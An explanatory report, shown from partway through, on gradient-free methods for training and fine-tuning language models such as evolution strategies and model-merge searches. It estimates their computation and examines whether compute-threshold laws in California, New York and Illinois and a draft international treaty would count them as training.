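| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 44.7 | 52.8 |

The gain came from making more updates. When Kaya and Hashemi instead used the saved evaluations to test twice as many noise directions per update, the results were about the same as EGGROLL's in 13 of 14 settings. They did not compare either method with reinforcement learning.

### Fine-tuning with EGGROLL

Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned RWKV-7, a family of recurrent language models. A recurrent model compresses its input into a memory of fixed size, so more copies of the model fit on a chip than with a transformer, the usual kind of language model, whose memory grows with every token.

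On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% accuracy with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, given the same time on a single chip. EGGROLL generated 1,024 answers at once and GRPO only 64. EGGROLL also did better than GRPO on GSM8K with a 7-billion-weight model.

The largest model had 14 billion weights and trained for 12 hours on 32 chips. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 contest. Each contest has 30 problems, so the model solved about five more on the first and eight more on the second. On a third contest, HMMT 2025, accuracy rose only from 11% to 13%. The researchers could not compare these results with GRPO because they did not have enough memory to run it on a model this size.

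Recurrent models suit EGGROLL especially well, so its lead over GRPO may not carry over to transformers. On Qwen3-4B-Base, a transformer, EGGROLL raised the average score on five mathematics tests from 28.0% to 41.4%, the same average another team had reported for reinforcement learning. The independent comparisons of ES and GRPO also found them broadly competitive.

Other researchers have since fine-tuned transformers of similar size. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted problems of suitable difficulty more heavily and repeated those the model rarely solved. It reports gains on Countdown with a 14-billion-weight model. The method changes all the weights, yet it took less time and memory than a version of GRPO that trains only a small add-on.

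### A language model trained from scratch

To test EGGROLL on pretraining, Sarkar's team designed a model called EGG that would be hard to train by backpropagation. EGG is a recurrent network with six layers, a width of 256 and about 4.9 million weights, and it predicts text one character at a time.

EGG's weights are all whole numbers from −127 to 127, which fit into eight bits. Backpropagation relies on small, precise changes, so developers normally keep some numbers in floating-point form during training, even if the finished model uses integers. EGG uses integers throughout. It also relies on clipping instead of the usual non-linear functions between layers. Any result above 127 becomes 127, and any result below −127 becomes −127.

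The training adapted EGGROLL to whole numbers. For each noise pattern, two copies of the model processed the same text, 100 characters at a time, one with the pattern added to its weights and the other with it subtracted. The pattern scored +1 if the first copy predicted the text better, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they tied. A weight then moved by one whole step if the combined evidence from all the patterns passed a threshold. The threshold rose during training, so by round 1,000 only about 6% of the weights changed per round.

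The researchers tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576, each time with 16 text sequences per round, and compared the results with a transformer trained by backpropagation:

| | EGG, largest population | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Recurrent, 6 layers, width 256 | Transformer, 6 layers, width 256 |
| Number format | 8-bit integers | 32-bit floating point |
| Training method | EGGROLL | Backpropagation with plain gradient steps |
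| Sequences per round | 16 | 16 |
| Relative GPU-hours | About 180 | 1 |
| Test error (bits per byte) | 3.40 | 3.58 |

Bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts the next character. Guessing evenly among 256 possible characters gives 8 bits. An error of 3.40 bits means the model typically gave the correct character a probability of about 9.5%, compared with 8.4% for the baseline.

Larger populations did much better than a population of two, which is similar to the MeZO method, but the benefit levelled off. The project page for *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* gives an error of 3.41 for an earlier run with 262,144 copies, so quadrupling the population gained almost nothing. A likely reason is that larger populations also need more text. In further tests, a population needed roughly one sequence per 4,096 copies to do nearly as well as it could. The largest population would therefore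 have needed 256 sequences per round instead of 16.

### Why this does not show that large models can be pretrained

The experiment shows that a developer can pretrain a language model stably without backpropagation or floating-point arithmetic. The two models differed in architecture and number format as well as training method, so the comparison does not show that ES is the better method.

The baseline was also weak. It used plain gradient steps, as in the two-weight example at the start, whereas developers normally train language models with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. Sixteen sequences per step is also very few. *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used 512 in an experiment on models with 125 million to 1.5 billion weights.

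The biggest obstacle is how quickly computation grows with model size. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) explains that the random error in an update grows in proportion to the number of weights and shrinks in proportion to the number of noise directions. To keep the error constant, a model with ten times as many weights needs ten times as many directions. Each forward pass also takes ten times as much arithmetic, so the computation per update grows a hundredfold, compared with tenfold for backpropagation.

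Fine-tuning largely avoids this problem because only a few directions in weight space seem to matter for a pretrained model. Researchers have not shown that the same is true of a model with random weights, which has no existing abilities to adjust.

### Pretraining experiments in 2026

Chaubard and colleagues at Stanford carried out the largest study of the question so far. They used an estimated 80,000 GPU-hours, but their models had at most 8.44 million weights. They compared several gradient-free methods at about 150 GPU-hours each:

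| Method | Test error (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| EGGROLL, the team's own version | 3.19 |
| Spall's 1992 method, 64 to 1,024 noise directions | 2.89–3.04 |
| Two separate models, each trained on half of the text | 2.54 |

These figures are not comparable with the 3.40 for EGG, because the teams used different texts. The EGGROLL version here also used ordinary floating-point numbers. With Spall's method, 1,024 directions gave no better result than 64, because each update took longer and so the model received fewer of them.

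Splitting the model helped because each half had its own score, so noise in one half no longer blurred the score of the other. However, the halves cannot learn from each other's text. The training was also not entirely gradient-free. The researchers calculated exact gradients for the output layer, which is possible without a backward pass through the rest of the network.

Ma and colleagues tried a much larger model, a transformer with 355 million weights. With a MeZO-style method, the error stalled at around 8.5, while AdamW brought it below 3.0 in the same number of steps. Guessing evenly among all tokens gives an error of about 10.8, so the gradient-free model had learned very little. Each update uses one noise direction among 355 million dimensions, so it is almost at right angles to the gradient.

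This is strong evidence against pretraining with tiny populations, but Sarkar's team had already found that these don't work. Nobody in these studies tried a million copies on a model of this size. Chaubard and colleagues mention another project that pretrained GPT-2 Small, which has about 125 million weights, using noise with a different compact structure.

A more optimistic paper, *Scaling Recurrent Neural Networks to a Billion Parameters with Zero-Order Optimization* (Chaubard and Kochenderfer, 2025), reports that gradient-free training of recurrent networks converged as fast as backpropagation, or up to 19 times faster. Backpropagation is at a particular disadvantage here because it has to store intermediate results for every token in a long text. In later work with Ré, Chaubard and Kochenderfer still treat the growth of random error with model size as a central problem.

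### Fine-tuning compressed models

Companies often quantise a finished model, rounding each weight to 8 bits (256 possible values) or even 4 bits (16 values). The rounding can damage the model, and the wide gaps between possible values make further training difficult.

Sarkar's team quantised an RWKV model with 7 billion weights to 8 bits, after which it could not solve any of the GSM8K problems in the test. They then used EGGROLL to bring its predictions on worked solutions closer to those of the original model, and it could solve some of the problems again.

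In *Quantized Evolution Strategies*, Xu, Miikkulainen and Qiu (2026) trained quantised models directly on Countdown. The main difficulty is that an ES update is usually smaller than one step, the gap between adjacent permitted values of a weight. If a weight's update is +0.2 steps every round, it rounds to zero each time and the weight never changes. Their method, QES, carries the remainder forward, so after three rounds the total is 0.6, which rounds up to one step.

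Storing a precise remainder for every weight would take more memory than the quantised weights themselves. QES therefore saves only the random seeds and scores from about the last 50 rounds and recalculates the remainders from those.

| Model | Bits per weight | Before (%) | QuZO (%) | QES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4 | 2.8 | 14.3 | 31.9 |
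| Qwen2.5-3B | 8 | 4.5 | 15.9 | 37.4 |

QES did better in every case than QuZO, an earlier gradient-free method for quantised models (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, *QuZO*, 2025), but quantisation still lowers scores. In Qiu's experiments, ES raised the unquantised versions of these models to 37.3% and 60.5%, although with 500 rounds of training instead of 300.

*Fine-tuning Quantized Neural Networks with Zeroth-order Optimization* instead adds noise to the scaling factors that a quantised model uses to convert its rounded weights back into ordinary numbers, and leaves the rounded weights unchanged. For 4-bit models, this needs less than an eighteenth of the memory of ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning.

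### Training on hardware built for inference

The EGGROLL project page claims that the method "effectively eliminates the barrier between inference and training", meaning that any system that can serve a model with many small add-ons at once can also train all of that model's weights. Companies already serve models this way when customers have their own fine-tuned versions of a shared model. Sarkar's team added an extension to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, to turn it into a training tool. Training this way needed barely more memory than inference.

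Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, estimate that training a 30-billion-weight model takes about 600 gigabytes of memory with the usual gradient method and about 60 gigabytes with forward passes alone. Ma and colleagues found that a 24-gigabyte inference card could run all their models, including one with 1.5 billion weights, but that backpropagation with AdamW needed more memory than the card had at 355 million weights.

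Ordinary training also needs fast connections between chips, because the chips exchange gradients as large as the model. In Sarkar's integer experiments, each pair of copies produced only a score of +1, −1 or 0, and five such scores fit in one byte. The scores from a million copies then take up about 105 kilobytes per round, whatever the size of the model.

An inference chip could therefore do this kind of training even if it did not support backward passes, had too little memory for gradients and had only a slow network. If the model uses integers throughout, as EGG does, the chip would not need floating-point arithmetic either. Whether a limit expressed in floating-point operations would cover such training is a legal question, discussed further under thresholds.

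For now, this matters mainly for fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues found a use for inference chips in pretraining, but only to assist a machine that trains by backpropagation. The assistants run forward passes to estimate how sharply the error curves along each weight, and the main machine uses these estimates to adjust its steps. With this method, a model with 770 million weights took 3.9 hours to reach the error that AdamW reached in 7.5 hours. The researchers simulated the assistants on the same eight training chips and assumed that sending the model to them would not be the main bottleneck, so they have not yet shown that the method works on real idle servers.

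### Trading computation for data

Repeating backpropagation on the same batch of text with the same weights gives the same gradient. With ES, a developer can always get a more accurate update from the same text by testing more random changes to the weights. In the EGG experiment, every population used the same amount of text per round, so the improvement from larger populations came entirely from extra computation.

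The copies can also process the same text. EGG performed about as well with 512 copies processing each sequence as with only two, provided the population was large enough. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that ES could be useful when data is scarce but compute is plentiful.

This may not be the best use of the computation. A developer with 180 times the computing budget could instead train a larger model by backpropagation or train on the same text many times, and the experiment did not include either option.

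## How much computation does a search without gradients use?

Nearly all the computation in a gradient-free run goes into forward passes, so anyone who knows the model's size and the number of tokens the variants process can estimate the total.

### Operations per token

For a model with P weights, a forward pass takes about 2P FLOP per token and a backward pass takes about 4P, so ordinary training takes about 6P FLOP per token.

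*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used this arithmetic to compare the computation used to train several models. P includes only the weights that a token passes through. Many large models send each token through a small part of the network, so they use much less computation per token than their total size suggests. The estimates also leave out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention typically made up less than 10% of the total for the models in that paper, but its share grows with the length of the text.

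An ES run makes only forward passes, so its cost is:

2P × population × rounds × tokens per evaluation

The last term is the total length of what one copy reads and writes in a round, which is the number of prompts times the average combined length of a prompt and its answer. Scoring adds almost no computation if a program checks the answers, but it roughly doubles the total if another model of the same size reads and judges them.

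Generating the noise adds little computation. Qiu and colleagues' code generates each copy's noise three times per round: to change the weights, to restore them and to compute the update. If it takes 20 operations to draw a random number, scale it and add it to a weight, the noise takes 60P operations per copy for a model with P weights. If the copy processes 100,000 tokens in the round, its forward passes use 200,000P operations, so the noise adds 0.03%.

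Ba and colleagues had each of eight chips compute the whole update, which means generating the noise ten times instead of three, but this is still a tiny share of the total computation. Generating the noise adds a significant share only if each copy processes very few tokens. Qiu's experiment on short answers had two training prompts. If each prompt involved 50 tokens, the forward passes would take only 200P operations per copy, and generating the noise would add almost a third to that.

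### An ES run with 7 billion weights

For the Countdown experiments, Qiu's team used 30 copies, 500 rounds and 200 training problems. With an assumed average of 500 tokens for each problem and answer, a model with 7 billion weights needs:

- 30 × 500 × 200 = 3 million answers
- 3 million × 500 = 1.5 billion tokens
- 1.5 billion × 2 × 7 billion = 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. At that speed, one A100 would complete the Countdown run in about 19 hours, although no chip reaches full speed in practice.

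To teach a 3-billion-weight model Sudoku, Qiu's team ran 2,500 rounds in which 32 copies of the model each answered 800 puzzles, for a total of 64 million answers. At 500 tokens per answer, that is 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nine times as much as the Countdown run, although the model was less than half the size.

### Why GRPO uses more operations but may not cost more

GRPO needs about 2P FLOP per token to generate answers and 6P to train on them, or 8P in all. On the same 1.5 billion tokens, it would use 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, four times as much as ES.

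Gan and Isola also use 8P, but they count different passes. Their figure covers one forward and one backward pass through the model being trained, plus one forward pass through a frozen copy of the original model, which GRPO needs to penalize moving too far from the original. Including the computation for generating answers would bring the total to about 10P. Gan and Isola put PPO, the older reinforcement learning method, at 14P.

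A run with fewer operations does not always need less chip time, because chips perform some operations much more efficiently than others. Besta and colleagues distinguish the amount of work from its depth, the number of steps that have to happen one after another. A model needs about 500 forward passes in a row to write a 500-token answer, because each token depends on the one before. Learning from the finished answer takes one forward and one backward pass, because all the tokens are already known and the chip can process them together. ES skips those two passes but still has to generate answers token by token, so it saves only the operations that chips perform most efficiently.

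On the other hand, ES can run on cheaper hardware. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) describes a different gradient-free method, Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the scores so far to choose what to try next. It needs no more memory than inference. For models with 7 to 8 billion weights, GRPO's backward pass takes an extra 1.6 to 10.4 gigabytes for every four answers it trains on. On a 24-gigabyte card, GRPO could not fit even four answers with three of the four models tested, while the gradient-free method could process 10 to 71 answers at once with all four.

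### Measured comparisons with GRPO

The total cost also depends on how many answers each method needs, and the published comparisons differ widely on this:

| Comparison | What the researchers kept equal | ES computation relative to GRPO | Higher accuracy with one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Total number of answers | About a quarter | ES, on all 7 models |
| Abdi and colleagues | Answers per update | About a quarter on most tasks | GRPO, in 7 of 8 comparisons |
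| Ba and colleagues | FLOP | Equal | GRPO, on all 4 models |
| Hoy and colleagues, 100 ES rounds | Neither | 3.7 times | ES, on 3 of 4 tasks |
| Hoy and colleagues, 300 ES rounds | Neither | 11 times | ES, on all 4 tasks |

The two estimates of a quarter follow from the 2P and 8P formulas and assume answers of equal length. Abdi and colleagues themselves describe the computing requirements of ES and GRPO as comparable. They gave both methods the same batch size and number of answers, and on every task except Countdown, ES reached its best score after a similar number of updates to GRPO. The two methods therefore generated similar numbers of answers on those tasks, but GRPO also had to learn from its answers by backpropagation.

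Ba's team matched the FLOP by giving ES 32 copies and GRPO eight answers per prompt, so ES generated four times as many answers with the same estimated computation. This estimate uses Gan and Isola's figure of 8P for GRPO. At 10P, GRPO would have used a quarter more computation than ES, which would slightly weaken GRPO's lead.

Hoy and colleagues measured the largest difference in computation. If GRPO takes 8P per token, their ES runs processed about 15 times as many tokens as GRPO in 100 rounds and 44 times as many in 300. The additional 200 rounds raised accuracy by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points, depending on the task.

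ES beat GRPO on most tasks only when it used more computation, except in Qiu's experiments, where the GRPO baselines may have been weak. ES therefore probably does not need much less computation to reach the same accuracy when the model gives one answer per question. The computation the two methods use usually differs by no more than about a factor of ten, which is small compared with the range that compute thresholds cover.

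Bayesian optimisation seems to use much less computation than either. According to *How Low Can You Go*, a typical run used about 30% of GRPO's training FLOP. On two mathematics tests, Bayesian optimisation overtook GRPO's final accuracy after 2,000 answers, while a typical GRPO run generated 101,000. If the answers were equally long, those 2,000 took about half a percent of GRPO's computation. However, GRPO had improved the models by only about one percentage point, so Bayesian optimisation needed only a small improvement to overtake it.

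Using little computation in training can also mean using a lot later. RandOpt, the random-guessing method, for example, normally runs 50 models to answer each question. If each model has 7 billion weights and each answer is 500 tokens long, the additional forward passes for about 61,000 answers would use as much computation as the whole Countdown run. Gan and Isola show that a developer can reduce this computation by training a single model to imitate the 50.

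### The cost of a merge search

Building a merged model takes only a few operations per weight, so nearly all the computation in a merge search goes into testing the candidates. The cost is:

2P × trials × problems × tokens per problem

A search with 1,000 trials, 1,000 problems per trial, 500 tokens per problem and 7 billion weights would use 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Akiba and colleagues used similar settings but 1,069 problems, which raises the total to 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Their search over the order of layers was larger. It ran 100 rounds of 128 candidates, and each candidate answered 200 problems, for a total of 2.56 million answers. If the candidates had about 10 billion weights, like the final model, this search used about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

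An A100 at full speed would perform 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in about six hours. *Model Merging* estimates that the 1,000-trial search would take 62 days on one Nvidia 4090, a graphics card for gaming. Each answer would take about five seconds, and assuming 500 tokens per answer, the card would run at around 1% of its maximum speed. Processing many answers at once would make the search much faster without changing the number of operations.

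The estimate comes from *MERGE³* (2025), which describes a search method that uses less computation by scoring candidates on fewer problems. The computation needed is proportional to the number of problems, so using 100 instead of 1,000 would cut it to a tenth, but each candidate's score would be less accurate.

### Compared with pretraining

A model with 7 billion weights takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP to pretrain on a trillion tokens, and developers now often use several trillion for models of this size. The table assumes 500 tokens per answer for the searches:

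| Activity | Weights (billions) | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Merge search over mixtures of weights | 7 | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| ES on Countdown | 7 | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Merge search over the order of layers | 10 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| ES on Sudoku | 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ |
| Further training of one merge parent on Japanese text | 7 | 4.2 × 10²¹ |
| Pretraining on 1 trillion tokens | 7 | 4.2 × 10²² |
| Pretraining on 10 trillion tokens | 7 | 4.2 × 10²³ |

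Pretraining on a trillion tokens takes 2,000 times as much computation as the Countdown run and over 5,000 times as much as the search over mixtures. Only one of the three parents in Akiba's merge was trained further on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text, and that training took over 500 times as much computation as the search. The estimate for this training fits Akiba's figure of more than 10,000 GPU-hours. If the chips were A100s, they would have run at a little over a third of full speed, which is normal for training.

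Ordinary fine-tuning also uses little computation compared with pretraining. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that it used around 1% of pretraining computation in most cases, and up to about 14% in the largest case they knew of. Reinforcement learning runs have grown since then. The Countdown run, at 0.05% or less, is small even compared with the 2024 estimates.

A small amount of computation can greatly improve a model's abilities. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation. These estimates cover many techniques, not gradient-free search in particular. But the merge search raised the best score on Japanese mathematics from 30% to 52% using less than a five-thousandth of the computation needed to pretrain the model on a trillion tokens.

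### How large a search would have to be

A gradient-free run on a model with 7 billion weights needs about 7 × 10¹² forward tokens to reach 10²³ FLOP. That much computation is ten times the draft treaty's proposed approval threshold and a hundredth of the European Union's threshold. If each answer were 500 tokens long, the run would have to generate 14 billion answers, as many as almost 4,800 Countdown runs. This would take more than 500 A100s a week at full speed, and far more A100s at the lower speeds that chips reach when they generate text.

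The experiments so far are much smaller. The largest fine-tuning run with EGGROLL used 32 chips for 12 hours. Even if each chip had performed 1,000 trillion operations per second without pause, the run would have used only 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

A developer with more resources could make a run larger in several ways. Starting from the Countdown example:

| Change | FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |
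| 700 billion weights instead of 7 billion | 2.1 × 10²¹ |
| 50,000 tokens per answer instead of 500 | 2.1 × 10²¹ |
| 3,000 copies instead of 30 | 2.1 × 10²¹ |
| Larger model and longer answers | 2.1 × 10²³ |
| All three changes | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Increasing the model's size has the most predictable effect of these changes. Larger models don't seem to need more copies, so the computation used for fine-tuning should grow only in proportion to the number of weights in use.

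Longer tasks are the most likely change, because developers now want models that can work on software or research for hours. One attempt at such a task can easily use 50,000 tokens. The actual amount of computation would be higher than the table shows, because attention accounts for a larger share of it in long texts.

A larger population doesn't use more computation if each copy does proportionally less work. Thirty copies that answer 200 problems each generate 6,000 answers per round, and so do 6,000 copies that answer one problem each. An inspector therefore could not work out how much computation a search used from the population size alone.

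Training from scratch would take far more computation than any of these fine-tuning runs. The small EGG model took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as its baseline, and up to about 4,096 copies could share each piece of text with little loss. If a developer used that many copies per text for a model with 7 billion weights, gradient-free pretraining on a trillion tokens would take:

2 × 7 billion × 1 trillion × 4,096 = 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

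That is almost 1,400 times the computation backpropagation would use and more than five times the European threshold. The real figure would probably be higher, since larger untrained models seem to need more noise directions. If a law is worded so that it counts forward passes, a developer could not stay under its compute threshold by pretraining this way. However, a search can fine-tune an existing model and improve it noticeably with less than a thousandth of the computation used to pretrain it.

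## Would a definition of training keyed to backward passes miss these methods?

A rule that recognised training only by its backward passes would miss an evolution strategy (ES) run of any size and most searches for merges. However, neither the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty nor the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois define training that way. The draft treaty explicitly includes methods that do not use gradients. The state laws leave "training" undefined and count fine-tuning and other material changes to a model, whatever method the developer uses.

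It is harder to word a definition that includes evolutionary search but leaves out everyday activities, such as comparing two models on a test.

### Four ways to define training

A law could recognise training by what the computer does, what happens to the model, what the developer is trying to achieve, or what the model learns from:

| Test | An activity is training if |
|---|---|
| Operation | the computer runs backward passes or computes gradients |
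| Result | the model has different weights afterwards |
| Purpose | the developer optimises the model's parameters, by any method |
| Exposure | the model learns from data |

The operation test is the easiest to state precisely, but it would be a poor legal definition even if evolutionary methods did not exist. Researchers sometimes run backward passes to find which parts of an input most affected an output, and the test would count this as training even though it changes no weights. A strict version would also count EvoGM's merge search as training, because that search trains two small helper networks by backpropagation, but would treat a similar search by CMA-ES as ordinary use.

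A law that mentioned gradients instead of backward passes might cover an ES, because an ES update approximates a gradient. A developer could argue that it had only compared scores, and a court would then have to decide whether estimating a gradient counts as computing one.

Methods for detecting training rely on the backward pass more than the law does. Rahman and Tajdari's work on recognising training, for example, relies partly on the extra computation that backward passes need. A regulator whose instruments detect only backpropagation could therefore miss other kinds of training that its definition covers.

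Scher and colleagues use the result test in one part of their draft treaty. Their definition of the methods used to create frontier models includes architectures, data curation and training algorithms, but excludes "methods that do not change the parameters of a trained model", such as prompting. The result test would be too broad as a complete definition of training, because quantising a finished model can change nearly all of its weights, and few people would call that training.

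The exposure test is close to the usual textbook explanation. Heim and Koessler describe training as a process in which a model "is exposed to a large amount of data" and learns by "adapting the parameters". This fits pretraining well, but it fits less well when the model learns from a score, because the developer may need very little data. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment on short answers, for example, ES changed all of a model's weights using two training prompts. The same problem can arise with GRPO, so it is not specific to gradient-free methods.

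Heim and Koessler were explaining the term and did not offer a legal definition. They also advise regulators to count only the computation used for pretraining towards a threshold, which would exclude fine-tuning whether or not it uses backpropagation.

### The draft treaty

The draft treaty bases its main definition on the purpose test. It defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". An ES is a search method that optimises parameters, so the definition includes it whether or not it counts as gradient-based.

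The definition also lists examples, including pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". A hyperparameter is a setting, such as the learning rate, that governs how a developer makes or trains a model. The settings of a merge recipe fit this description because each new set of values produces a model with new weights.

The draft defines "parameters" unusually broadly, as "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network", and gives weights only as an example. The order in which a model uses its layers also specifies how information moves through it, so the definition can include a search that changes only this order, without changing any weights.

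Scher and colleagues chose broad terms partly because, they argue, a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to develop other kinds of AI that fall outside the definition. They also want to be able to restrict research on other approaches later, such as fast genetic algorithms, if these seem likely to lead to superintelligence. They concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, since it could include spellcheckers.

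A developer must report the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation before starting a run above the draft's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must approve the run in writing. They also check that the code uses only techniques on a list of approved methods maintained by an expert organisation called the Coalition Technical Body.

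The draft's ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP for most training runs but at 10²³ FLOP for post-training. Any training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, so the lower limit would apply to an ES run on one of today's open models. Scher and colleagues explain that governments cannot stop people from using weights that are already public but can stop them from making large changes to those weights.

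The draft would also restrict some research on training methods. One clause covers methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". Most ES research would not fit that description, since it usually aims to save memory and to train on scores that have no gradient. Another clause covers distributed training that could let a developer build superintelligence outside monitored facilities. Some ES research might fall under this clause, because the machines in an ES run need to exchange little more than scores and can be far apart.

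The same feature exposes a weakness in the treaty's monitoring. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could limit the speed of connections between chips, because training with 2025 algorithms needs much more bandwidth than inference does. An ES run could continue over slow connections, so this safeguard would not stop it, although the treaty would give inspectors the authority to do so.

### State laws and federal proposals

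California's SB 53, as enacted (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. None of these terms depends on backward passes, so fine-tuning with ES would count as fine-tuning, or at least as a material modification.

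The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same wording. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarizes the enacted Illinois law in similar terms in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

All three texts define a model weight as a numerical parameter that is "adjusted through training" and helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. But they do not define training or explain when a modification is material. As part of the exposure test, they also require a foundation model to be "trained on a broad data set". A general-purpose language model would meet that condition because of its pretraining, whatever a developer did to it later.

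The wording matters less for a company that has already used more than 10²⁶ operations to pretrain a model by backpropagation. It is already a frontier developer, so it gains nothing by switching to ES for post-training. In California, it must publish a transparency report before it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Large frontier developers must also explain how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report, and the law does not tie that decision to a training method.

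Someone who downloads a frontier model and improves it with a typical ES run would not be a frontier developer under California's definition, which requires the person to have used, or to intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A typical ES run uses about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, a five-millionth of that. The same would be true of someone who used GRPO for an equally small run.

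An Illinois General Assembly amendment states that people who make a "modified or derivative version" of someone else's frontier model are frontier developers only if they meet the definition with respect to the new version. The original developer does not become responsible for that version. It is less clear how the state laws would treat a merge of several companies' models, because they refer to modifications of "a preceding foundation model", in the singular.

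SB 1047, an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for modified models. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. An evolution strategies (ES) run fits the term "fine-tuning" more easily than a model merge does.

New York's original RAISE Act covered any model derived from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The legislature later removed this provision and adopted California's definition almost word for word, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The change replaced a named technique with the more general phrase about material modifications.

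In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft's definitions with those in the state laws and describes three notable differences, which concern a developer's revenue, catastrophic risk and safety incidents, not the method of training. The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group. Neither proposal is law.

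Legislators can also avoid a technical definition by letting an official decide. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a federal executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models without a compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models to include. An official can respond quickly to a new training method, but developers cannot tell in advance which models the scheme will include.

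### Five cases

The differences between the four tests become clearer with particular examples. The table shows whether each activity would count as training:

| Activity | Operation | Result | Purpose | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model with ES | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Training a model from scratch with ES | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Searching for the best mixture of several models' weights | No | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
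| Searching for the best order of several models' layers | No | Unclear | Depends on what a parameter is | Unclear |
| Choosing the best of several ready-made merges | No | No | Probably not | No |

Fine-tuning with ES is a simple case for most of the tests, because the developer changes all the weights to raise a score. The exposure test leaves some room for argument, because the model might see only 200 puzzles. But the puzzles determine the scores, and the scores determine the new weights, so the model learns from data in the ordinary sense.

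Training from scratch is a simpler case. EGG, the small language model that Sarkar's team trained with whole-number arithmetic, learned to predict text by processing text, so only the operation test would miss it.

A search over mixtures of weights produces a model whose weights match none of its parents'. But the search adjusts only the recipe for the mixture, so Sakana AI could claim it optimised six numbers and not a model with 7 billion weights. The draft treaty's reference to hyperparameter searches answers most of this objection, although it covers only "large-scale" searches and does not define the term. The exposure test is harder to apply because the scoring problems determined which recipe was selected, but the changes that recipe combined came from the parents' earlier training.

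Searching over the order of layers is the hardest case. Every weight in the finished model is an exact copy of a parent's weight, so the developer could reasonably say that no weight has changed. A regulator could reasonably answer that the model as a whole is new, since it has 10 billion weights and its two parents have 7 billion each. A result test would have to specify whether it compares individual weights or whole models.

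Sakana AI's search tuned scaling values between layers. These values work much like weights, but the state definitions do not settle whether they are weights. They are numerical parameters that affect the output, but to count as weights they must also be "adjusted through training". Whether they count therefore depends on whether the search is training, which the result test was supposed to determine.

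The draft treaty handles this case better, because the order of layers and the scaling values both specify how information moves through the network. The state laws may also cover it, since a material modification to a model need not change its existing weights. Ansari cites an analysis of four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a training threshold. Two of them are reusing components of existing models and making an existing model larger, and a merge that joins layers from two models does both.

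In the last case, a company downloads ten finished merges, runs them on the same benchmark and keeps the best. It creates no new model, so a sensible definition should leave this out. The purpose test, read literally, might include it, because the company has searched ten sets of parameters for the best one. The operation test excludes it, but only because there is no backward pass, so it would also exclude creating and testing a million new merges.

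### When a broad definition includes too much

Companies routinely compare finished models before they buy access to one, and researchers compare them to measure progress. If every comparison counted as a training run, people who never develop a model might have to file reports.

Developers also run hyperparameter sweeps, in which they train the same small model many times with different settings and keep the best version. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 billion weights 50 times, each time on 50 billion tokens. Each run takes 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the draft treaty's approval threshold, but the whole sweep takes 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is above it. If the sweep counts as a single training run, as the reference to hyperparameter searches suggests, the developer needs approval to make one small model.

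It makes sense to add the runs together, because a developer could otherwise divide a large search into many small pieces. The draft also usefully leaves out searches for the best prompt or the best settings for generating text, because they do not update any parameters.

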